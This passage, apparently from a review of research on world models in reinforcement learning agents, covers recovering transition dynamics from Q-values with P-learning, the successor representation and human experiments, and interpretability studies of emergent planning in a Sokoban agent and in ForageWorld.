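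Nayebi does use goals about observations. The agent bets on what it would observe after a fixed series of actions. A simple bet for or against an event shows only whether the agent considers it more likely than not, so even an optimal agent would bet the same way at 60% as at 80%. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The point at which it switches reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, an optimal agent's typical error is at most 0.05, and an average failure rate of 1% raises this to 0.15. However, the agent never chooses the actions that lead to the observations, so the result shows only that an agent that is good at forecasting contains accurate forecasts. This is less surprising than the same claim about an agent that is good at planning.

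Testing such an agent repeatedly is also difficult because its choices depend on what it has already observed, so the experimenter needs to recreate the same history for each test. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, make this possible by assuming that the environment returns to its starting point after each episode. They prove that in a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) with such resets, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

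Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time. If each of 20 observations has an even chance of matching the original, an exact repeat takes about a million attempts on average. Goyal and Yadav show that it is enough to come close to the same *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given the past observations. This adds only a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. Software agents and simulated robots can often restart from the same point, but a robot in a busy building cannot. In either case, the requirement that the agent be optimal is harder to meet.

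Hidden differences between environments also determine what an agent must remember. Suppose the one-way door in the lamp errand may be behind either lamp, and only a sign at the entrance shows which. The robot can no longer see the sign when it has to choose a lamp. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that an agent close enough to optimal in both versions of such a building must have different memories in each at the point of choice. If choosing the wrong lamp lowers the robot's chance of success by at least 0.7, and the robot comes within 0.1 of the best achievable in both versions, an observer could identify the version from its memory alone about 86% of the time (ignoring any discount for delay).

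A robot needs only one bit of memory to record which of two lamps to choose, just as Herbert needed only one bit to put a red can in the correct slot. Yamin and colleagues can recover the transition probabilities from memory only by assuming that it also contains enough information to estimate values for a further set of test goals. Without that information, the robot's memory could record which lamp to choose but not how likely the robot is to reach the dock from either one.

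## Agents that store values instead of simulating

An agent can look up a stored Q-value for each action and pick the highest, as the robot with stored success rates did for its two lamps. This can let it choose well between distant outcomes without simulating them.

An agent that stores values may still contain a world model, because its Q-values depend on where its actions lead. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, showed that a fully trained value function encodes its environment's dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, object that this result covers only deterministic worlds and a single goal, and rests on an assumption that rarely holds in practice. They work out how many goals an agent's values must cover before someone can recover the transition function from those values, including in worlds where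 actions have uncertain results.

### The Bellman equation

The Bellman equation connects each Q-value to the values one step later. The value of an action is the average, over all the states it might lead to, of the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of carrying on from there:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. Here r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the Q-value of the action the agent takes in s′ (or the average Q-value, if it randomises).

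Suppose a building has only two states, a corridor and a dock. In the corridor, a robot can wait or drive. Driving takes it to the dock 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. Once at the dock, it stays there. It earns 1 for every step that ends at the dock, and γ is 0.5.

- At the dock, V = 1 + 0.5V, so V = 2.
- In the corridor, the robot always drives, so V is the Q-value of driving. The equation is V = 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.5V), which gives V = 1.5.
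- Waiting in the corridor earns nothing now and postpones everything else by a step, so its Q-value is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

The robot compares 1.5 with 0.75 and drives. A model-free robot would learn the same two numbers from experience without ever estimating the 60%.

### Solving for the transition probabilities

Reinforcement learning normally treats the Q-values as the unknowns in this equation. Letcher and colleagues treat the transition probabilities as the unknowns instead. If we call r(s′) + γV(s′) the *arrival value* of a state, the dock has an arrival value of 2 and the corridor 0.75. Let p be the probability that driving reaches the dock. Then

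1.5 = 2p + 0.75(1 − p),

so p = 0.6.

With three possible next states, one equation is not enough to determine their probabilities. Suppose three rooms have arrival values of 2, 1 and 0, and an action has a Q-value of 1. The action might always lead to the second room, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. A second goal can distinguish these cases. If the rooms have arrival values of 0, 2 and 1 for that goal, the action's Q-value is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

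Each goal therefore adds one linear equation for every state and action. We can write them together as

W · P(s, a) = Q(s, a),

where W is a table of arrival values with a row for each goal and a column for each state, P(s, a) lists the unknown probabilities, and Q(s, a) lists the action's Q-values for all the goals.

### How many goals are enough

For worlds with finitely many states, Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers of goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards:

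| What each action can lead to | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| One certain state | 1 |
| At most N states, from a known list of N | N − 1 |
| At most N states, with no list | 2N − 1 |
| Any state | As many as there are states |

In the first case, the Q-value of an action equals the arrival value of the state it leads to, so we can identify that state by finding the one with the matching value. This fails if two states have the same arrival value. For example, in a maze with a reward only at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so we can't tell which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. Adding a small random amount to the reward for each square removes such ties.

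The middle rows cover sparse environments, such as a building where a robot can only move to a neighbouring spot in one step. If the N candidates are known, finding their probabilities requires N − 1 equations, because the probabilities must also sum to 1. Without a list of candidates, two rival models with N outcomes each may involve up to 2N states, so telling the models apart requires more equations.

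The goals have to differ in what they reward. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some worlds with four or more states, Q-values for a single goal are not enough to determine the transition probabilities, even if they are known for every policy and every discount factor. Suppose that an action leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, and that the rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. The action might lead to each room a third of the time, or to the room with reward 1 half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. The average reward is 1 per step either way, so at any discount factor, the action has the same Q-value in both cases.

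The guarantees are weaker for continuous states, such as positions and speeds. If the environment is deterministic and the agent receives a reward for coming within a fixed distance of a target, the proof requires targets throughout the state space and slightly beyond it. For continuous environments with uncertain outcomes, Letcher and colleagues prove their results only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

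### P-learning

In a small world, a computer can solve these equations directly. For larger ones, Letcher and colleagues introduce *P-learning*, which improves a model step by step:

1. Start with a guess at the transition function, such as an untrained neural network.
2. Pick a state, an action and a goal, and use the guess to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward for the predicted state to the discounted value that the agent has stored for it.
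4. Compare the total with the agent's Q-value for the original state and action, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat with other states, actions and goals.

Q-learning, a standard way of training model-free agents, makes a similar comparison but adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the model to fit them. P-learning takes no new samples from the environment because all its next states come from the model it is adjusting.

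When the model is a simple table of probabilities, each update is

P ← P − α · Wᵀ(WP − Q),

where α is a small step size and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Letcher and colleagues prove that this converges to whichever best-fitting solution is closest to the initial guess. If the goals do not determine the answer, the result therefore depends on where P-learning started. In the three-room example, suppose that only the first goal is available and the initial guess is one third for each room. This predicts a Q-value of 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 1, which is already correct, so P-learning would leave the guess unchanged even if the action never led to the middle room.

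When there are at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, so P-learning can produce a model even for an agent that has barely begun training. That model may be inaccurate and may even contain negative probabilities. A recovered model is therefore evidence that the agent has learned how its world works only if the model is accurate.

### Errors in the Q-values

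If the robot in the corridor had stored 1.4 for driving instead of 1.5, the corridor's arrival value would be 0.7, and the equation would give p = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54 instead of 0.6. The calculation divides by the gap between the two arrival values, here 1.3, so an error of the same size changes p more when the gap is small.

In general, let ε be the largest total error in the Q-values for any one state and action, summed over the goals. In a finite deterministic world, the matching method recovers every transition exactly if

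ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)),

where m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest gap between the arrival values of any two states, also summed over the goals. With Δ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and four actions, ε must be below about 0.011. Once ε reaches Δ/2, or 0.05 in this case, no method can guarantee the right answer.

When outcomes are uncertain, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to ε. The multiplier is large if the goals nearly duplicate one another, because their equations then add little new information. No method can guarantee an error below (1 + γ)ε/2.

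### Results in three environments

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on agents trained with PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. They recovered a model from each agent's Q-values, used that model to compute policies for new goals, and tried those policies in the real environment. They repeated every experiment 10 times.

*FourRooms* is a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms. The new goals included reaching a particular cell without entering an unsafe one.

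| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Performance on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes in the chosen direction half the time and to either side a quarter of the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

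The first two results match the theory. In the deterministic version, random additions to the rewards removed any ties. In the windy version, Letcher and colleagues supplied the information that a move can end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. With these five candidates, the theory requires four goals. They found the third result surprising because the general guarantee requires 68 goals. But no action leads to more than 16 cells, so by their result for sparse environments, 31 goals would be enough.

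In *Reacher*, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The state consists of the two joint angles and their velocities. The agent trained on only four targets, and its rewards depended only on the fingertip's position. The recovered model was still accurate for velocities as well as angles, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.00012. Velocity affects the values of position goals because the time the arm needs to reach a target depends on how fast it is already moving.

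Letcher and colleagues then used the model to compute policies for reaching three new goals: a point twice as far from the centre as any training target, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies were close to optimal.

The agent's Q-values were much less accurate than the model, with a normalised error of 0.57. One possible reason is that P-learning depends on how the values relate to one another. There is no reward away from the target, so the Bellman equation for a deterministic world there is Q(s, a) = γV(s′). If all the values for a goal are too high by the same factor, the equation still holds for the correct next state.

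The model's initial predictions probably helped too. The model network predicts *changes* in the state, and at first it predicts almost none, which is a reasonable approximation for an arm that moves only a little at each step. But an agent can't plan with a model in which nothing moves, so the Q-values must have supplied the useful information.

Agents that performed better also had more accurate models. Across 42 sizes of neural network, the rank correlation between an agent's reward and the error of its recovered model was −0.98. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a better agent always had a more accurate model.)

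In *MountainCar*, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. However, the models also shared most of their errors, some of which may come from the extraction method used for both agents.

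Planning in the position-trained agent's model also worked for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit or taking the shortest path to either of two positions.

### What the method needs besides behaviour

Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. P-learning also needs the Q-values, the reward function for each goal and the discount factor. An observer cannot work out the Q-values from the agent's choices, because many different sets of values produce the same choices. The robot in the corridor, for example, would drive whether its two values were 1.5 and 0.75 or 15 and 14.

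With this extra access, P-learning needs far fewer goals. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure of Richens and colleagues needs about 100,000 goals if it uses 50 tries for each transition. Q-values for 20 goals contain enough information to recover the same probabilities, exactly if the Q-values are exact. The goals are also simpler, since each can just reward reaching a single state.

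P-learning does not apply to agents that learn no Q-values. Letcher and colleagues have not extended it to partially observable environments or tested it in very large finite environments.

The paper describes the results on new goals as evidence of "hidden generalisation capabilities" in the agent. However, the Reacher agent could not pursue a velocity goal by itself, because it had stored values for only four fingertip positions. P-learning had to extract the model, and a separate planner had to use it.

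### The successor representation

An agent can also store predictions about *where* it will go, separately from how rewarding each place is. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of expected future visits. Russek and colleagues define each entry as

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)],

where the agent starts in state s and follows its policy, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. Each entry is therefore the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. To find the value of s, the agent multiplies its expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) review the uses of this idea in AI, psychology and neuroscience.

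Suppose that every trip in the lamp errand ends at either the dock or a charging point, and that the robot has stored the expected visits to both:

| First choice | Visits to dock | Visits to charging point |
|---|---|---|
| Near lamp | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Far lamp | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When only the dock earns a reward, the robot chooses the far lamp. If the reward moves to the charging point, the robot multiplies the same visits by the new rewards and gets 0.8 for the near lamp and 0.1 for the far one. It switches to the near lamp at once, which the stored-value robot could not do. *Reward Bases* explains that recomputing the values is trivial once the table is in memory.

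A change in the transitions is harder to deal with. If someone moves the one-way door behind the far lamp, the table still predicts 0.9 visits to the dock from there. Each entry combines many steps, so the robot has no separate entry for the door to correct. The robot updates a state's row only when it moves on from that state, so discovering the door near the end of a route does not change the rows for earlier states. To update those, it has to travel the route from the beginning, often several times.

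The successor representation contains one-step transition probabilities, averaged over the policy's actions. In the two-state building, a robot that always drives has 1.25 expected visits to the corridor, counting the present moment as one. This gives its chance of staying in the corridor at each step as (1 − 1/1.25)/0.5 = 0.4, which is correct. The representation holds no information about waiting, because the robot never waits. It therefore contains a partial world model, but the robot uses only the visit totals.

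### An experiment with people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested whether people store predictions of this kind. In their first experiment, each participant played 20 games with three stages:

1. The participant watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and learned which sequence paid more.
2. The participant saw the sequences again, but only from the second picture onwards. In eight games the two rewards had swapped places, in eight the two final pictures had swapped places, and in four nothing had changed.
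3. The participant rated the two *first* pictures again, according to which led to the greater reward.

Swapping the rewards and swapping the final pictures had the same effect on which first picture was better. Since participants did not see the first pictures in the second stage, they could update their ratings only by combining what they had just learned with what they already knew. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken both changes as measures of model-based learning. The three kinds of agent respond differently:

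| What the agent stores | Rewards swap | Final pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each first picture | Rating stays the same | Rating stays the same |
| Successor representation | Rating changes | Rating stays the same |
| One-step model | Rating changes | Rating changes |

The 58 participants in Momennejad and colleagues' analysis did not fit any row exactly. They changed their ratings more when the rewards had swapped than when the final pictures had (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they also changed them much more when the final pictures had swapped than when nothing had (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), which the successor representation alone cannot explain. They also took longer to answer when the final pictures had swapped. A mixture of the successor representation and a one-step model fitted the results best.

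The second experiment addressed the objection that people may simply find changed sequences harder to learn than changed rewards. Participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and Momennejad and colleagues recorded whether they changed their first move after learning about a change further on. In one new condition, the only change was a large reward in a final room, which made a different action best in the room before it. An agent with a successor representation would still fail, because its table predicts visits under its old choices.

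People found this condition about as hard as a change in the available routes (p = 0.58 for the difference). The odds of changing the first move after an ordinary change of reward were about 2.2 times the odds after a change in the routes, and about 1.9 times the odds in this condition. The difference is therefore unlikely to have come only from difficulty in learning new sequences.

### Testing an agent with a distant change

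The same design offers a way to test whether an artificial agent only looks up stored values:

1. Train the agent until it reliably makes the better choice at the start.
2. Change a transition much later in the task, so that the other choice becomes better.
3. Let the agent experience the change from a nearby state, without returning to the start.
4. Put the agent back at the start and record its first choice.
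5. Repeat the test with a change of reward, and with no change at all.

An agent that keeps its old choice after both the reward and a transition change is probably relying on stored values. An agent that adapts only to the reward change may have a successor representation. One that adapts to both changes has connected the new transition with what it already knew about the earlier steps.

An agent's failure to respond to a change is informative only if the agent has learned about the change. Momennejad and colleagues checked this in the first experiment by asking participants which of the two middle pictures they preferred. Experimenters can likewise test whether an artificial agent acts correctly near the changed transition.

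An agent could also succeed without simulating. After discovering the change, it could replay old experiences and update its stored values before it returns to the start, then look up the right choice. To rule this out, the experimenter can prevent the agent from training on anything except its new experience. The change must also be of a kind the agent has not met in training. The ZoneEnv robots, for example, could cope with new layouts without simulating anything.

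Even the Reacher agent, with its accurate model, would fail this test. If somebody stiffened one of the arm's joints, the agent's stored values would stay the same until it trained with the stiff joint, so P-learning would still recover the old dynamics from them.

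## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a model

A model-free agent can do more than look up stored values. One neural network learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by trial and error. Researchers who examined its inner workings in detail found that it plans routes for the boxes before it moves and replaces routes that lead nowhere. It is probably the clearest case so far of global planning in an agent that was not given a model.

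### The puzzle

Sokoban takes place on a small grid of walls and floor. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent has about 120 moves to get a box onto every target. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there permanently. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved.

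An agent that pushes boxes one at a time, always to the nearest free target, can block its own way. Suppose one target is in the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent has to push the near box aside, put the far box on its target, and then come back for the near one.

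Assigning a box to a target also limits the options for the other boxes. If one box can reach only the left-hand target and another can reach several, the agent must keep the left-hand target free for the first box, even if the other box is closer to it. There are 24 ways to pair four boxes with four targets, and the walls may rule out most of them.

Sokoban has only one of the four features that let Herbert rely on cues. The agent can see everything it needs, but moves can be irreversible, mistakes have serious consequences, and where one box ends up affects what the agent can do with the next.

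### The network

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. An LSTM is a neural network with a memory that it updates as new inputs arrive. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. The DRC that Bush and colleagues study has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates each square using the values for that square and its eight neighbours, and a summary of the whole grid.

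The network runs its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues call each run through the three layers a *tick*.

The training was model-free, so nothing in it required the agent to predict the next board. The agent's network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward, and training raised the probability of moves that led to more reward. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After 250 million moves on a set of 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

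Guez and colleagues had already argued that the DRC behaved as though it planned, because it learned from relatively little data, handled extra boxes, and did better with more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DRC's success rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first board ten times before moving. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network.

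### Finding a plan in the network's memory

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The predictions don't have to come from an explicit world model.

They guessed that a plan would take the form of arrows on the board. For each square, they asked two questions:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
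- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after a level had ended. They then trained *linear probes* to predict the answers from the network's memory at earlier moments. A linear probe is a classifier that adds up weighted activations. It can pick out information that a network already stores in a convenient form, but it is too simple to solve a Sokoban level itself. The smallest probes had 160 weights and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question. Others used the numbers for a 3 × 3 block of squares.

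As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself. For the network's second layer, the table gives the average of the F1 scores they report for each of the five answers. An F1 score is high only if a probe finds most instances of an answer and raises few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Averaging over the answers keeps "never", which is correct for most squares, from dominating the result.

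| Prediction | Squares the probe uses | From the network's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is unfair because one square of the board contains almost no information about the rest of the level. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer and still shows a large gap. On the network's memory, the larger probes do only slightly better than the single-square probes, so the network seems to store the information about each square at the matching position in its grid.

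Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of timed moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for this did only slightly better than the baseline, even with 10,240 weights, so the plan resembles a map of routes more than a list of timed moves.

Accurate probes do not prove that an agent plans. An agent that follows a fixed habit also behaves predictably, and a probe might decode its future behavior from its memory. Stronger evidence comes from how the map changes before the agent moves, and from what the agent does when somebody alters the map.

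### How the plan forms and changes

Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the map at successive ticks. Chains of arrows started at the boxes and at the targets, and grew until they met. The process resembles *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, except that the network can extend several routes during the same tick. Most planning algorithms in reinforcement learning search only forwards. Sokoban suits a search from both ends because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

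In one level, the map for the first three ticks showed both the upper-left and lower-left boxes going to the left-hand target, the only target the upper-left box could reach. Over the next two ticks, the lower-left box's route changed to a target at the top, which resolved the conflict before the agent had pushed either box. In another level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching part of the level. The network replaced this route with a longer one.

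In such cases, the maps show only that the arrows changed in a useful way, though Bush and colleagues describe the agent as seeming to "realize" that its plan will fail. The researchers designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often the network corrects itself.

The researchers also changed the walls in the middle of a level. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another way round in all five of their examples. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network switched to it in some levels and kept the old route in others. They suggest that the network may treat a completed route as needing no further search. Unlike the stored-value robot, which had to try an improved route to discover it, the Sokoban agent could see that the wall had gone.

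### Time to think

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move to see what the network did with the 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the map's predictions of the agent's later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

A more specific test used levels like the one with the blocked corridor. The agent started next to the near box, and the corridor was 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps of thinking at these lengths to solve at least half of the levels. In the longest corridors, the map at first showed the agent pushing the near box straight onto the near target. Over the extra steps, a chain grew back from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the near box out of the way.

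An agent would need more time for a longer corridor if its search moves along the corridor, but there is no obvious reason it would if it looks up stored values. With the same weights, the network can therefore behave like a local planner when it has to move at once and like a global planner when it has time.

The arrow maps and the benefit from extra time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Extra time reliably improved its performance only once the probes could decode its plans well.

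### Altering the plan

A plan could be visible in the network's memory without affecting the agent's moves, so Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed what the agent did. They used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without this intervention, the agent chose the short option.

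The researchers then added a probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They compared the results with those for random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Agent took the long path | Same, random pattern | Box took the long route | Same, random pattern |
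|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between repetitions, and a success rate of about 30% suggests that disruption alone sometimes pushes the agent off the short route. The trained patterns worked much better, even though they directed the agent only at the start of the long route and the network had to plan the rest. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" patterns, success fell much further for the agent's own path than for the box's route.

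Another experiment gives better evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues used 200 blocked-corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. They added only the pattern for the agent walking through the corridor entrance, with nothing about the box. When they added it to the second layer, the agent solved many of the levels. Information about where the agent needed to walk changed where it pushed the box, as one would expect if the network detected a conflict between the two.

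### The mechanism behind the plans

Taufeeque and colleagues set out to explain how a DRC network produces the map. They studied another copy, which had trained for 2 billion moves, and found they could read its plans without probes. The 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square form 32 grids, called *channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

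They classified 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the next 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

To check the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The success rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to all the path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, and by 10.5% for the 37 channels outside that group. They also edited the box channels to make the agent take a different move that they had chosen. This worked in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% when they used the equivalent probes.

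The network builds its routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Some kernels respond to the boxes, the targets and the agent, and start short chains beside them.
2. *Plan-extension kernels* lengthen the chains. If "box right" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the next square to the left. Weaker kernels let a chain turn a corner, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.
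3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a chain from running through them.
4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The plan-extension kernels also let the network abandon bad routes, because they pass on negative values as well as positive ones. When a chain hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along it. In one level, a chain growing back from a target continued straight at a junction and hit a wall. The negative value weakened the route back to the junction, where the other branch replaced it and led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values beside the wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

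They repeated this change in 512 levels, in places where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the difference to the short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, such as the competition between directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more separately trained networks, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. In the network they studied most closely, the competition between directions had developed after 19 million moves, less than 1% of the training.

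### A world model or rules for Sokoban?

Both teams describe what the network has learned cautiously. Bush and colleagues say its memory can "perhaps" be seen as an implicit model of the environment, because it represents future actions and predicts their relevant consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues say the kernels represent part of a learned transition model.

The kernels contain some of the most important rules in Sokoban's transition function, namely that a push moves a box one square and that a wall stops it. Another connection copies a box's downward route into an agent channel, shifted up one square to where the agent has to stand to push the box down. The map shows which way boxes will go, but neither team found a prediction of the whole board, such as where everything will be after seven moves. The map is therefore a partial world model, like the models of useful actions that Khetarpal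 and colleagues study.

These rules are a world model even though they apply only to Sokoban, because Sokoban's transition function consists of exactly such rules. How flexibly the network can use them matters more. It can plan for new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, including levels with five or six boxes, and it plans routes even on boards from which the researchers have removed the agent. However, it has no input for a goal such as "solve the level without entering the left-hand column". The rules are also built into its weights, so if every push began to move a box two squares, the plan-extension kernels would still extend each route by one square.

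The network is also limited in how long a route it can plan. It trained only on small boards, so its activations fade as a chain grows. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag levels of different sizes, and it solved them up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25. So the network had the right rule for extending a route but could not apply it enough times in a row.

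The network also compares routes rather crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left, and it chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one two, it chose the short one. It normally chooses short routes because they usually connect first, not because it adds up the length of each.

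For this reason, Taufeeque and colleagues loosely compare the values in the path channels to Q-values. Positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger direction. However, the values do not fall as the route gets longer, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. Unlike the stored-value robot, the network computes these values anew for each board.

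They also call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network disregards length, which is a small example of a learned goal that differs from the training reward.

This agent comes closest to global planning among those described so far that were not given a model. Success on so many different levels requires knowledge of consequences, and the network contains some of that knowledge and uses it to test routes before the agent moves. It does not simulate in the usual sense of predicting one board after another. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not explain why the agent has a partial model, because the theorem assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, and Sokoban has dead ends.

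Much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its channels. They do not know what makes it switch from working on one box to another, or why moving the agent one square can needlessly change the plan.

The DRC's design also gives it an advantage, since its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a network with 24 processing blocks and no memory between moves. This network seems to refine its plan from one block to the next. They also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the agent, and describe its planning there as forward-looking, with a varying horizon. They say it is still an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

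### ForageWorld, where the agent sees only its surroundings

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a much less tidy environment called ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid of which the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Eating the cows in one place leaves fewer there for a while, so the agent has to move on and return later. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Each episode takes place in a new arena and can last up to 100,000 steps, though the agent usually dies sooner.

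The agent was a standard model-free agent with a 512-unit recurrent memory that had no built-in correspondence to the map. In most experiments, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained it to report its position relative to its starting point.

The agent's behaviour looked purposeful. In a new arena, it made widening loops around the starting point, much as ants and bees do when they search. Later it travelled more directly between places where it had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which food patch it chose, starting 50 steps before it ate. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen many cows, and avoided those where it had met predators. Versions without memory got stuck in small loops and died much earlier.

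Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that a linear decoder, similar to Bush and colleagues' probes, could use the agent's memory to predict where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, relative to the starting point, more accurately than their baseline. It could do the same for past positions. They interpret this as a capacity for planning that emerged without an explicit world model.

The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban. An agent's current position is a good predictor of its future position, and training had taught this agent to keep track of where it was. For instance, an agent near the edge of the arena will probably be closer to the middle later, particularly if it often returns to its starting point. A decoder could use such regularities even if the agent chose each move as it went along. Decoders for positions relative to the agent did no better than chance.

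Removing the extra training task weakens the case further. Without it, the decoder could no longer predict positions better than chance, but the agent's patterns of movement hardly changed. The agent did perform worse in large arenas, so tracking its position was useful. But its purposeful-looking movement does not seem to depend on the signal that Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat as evidence of planning. The agent may still have planned in a form that a linear decoder could not detect.

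Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning. An agent heading for food might be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment using memory, or following a simple rule. They conclude that success in ForageWorld requires memory, and that planning helps but is not necessary.

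The study also cannot show that the agent did not use a world model, because the researchers used the decoders to test for positions, not for knowledge of what each action does. An intervention like those in Sokoban would be more informative about planning. If researchers changed the agent's memory so that the decoder predicted a different food patch, and the agent then went there, this would show that the predicted position helped determine its route.

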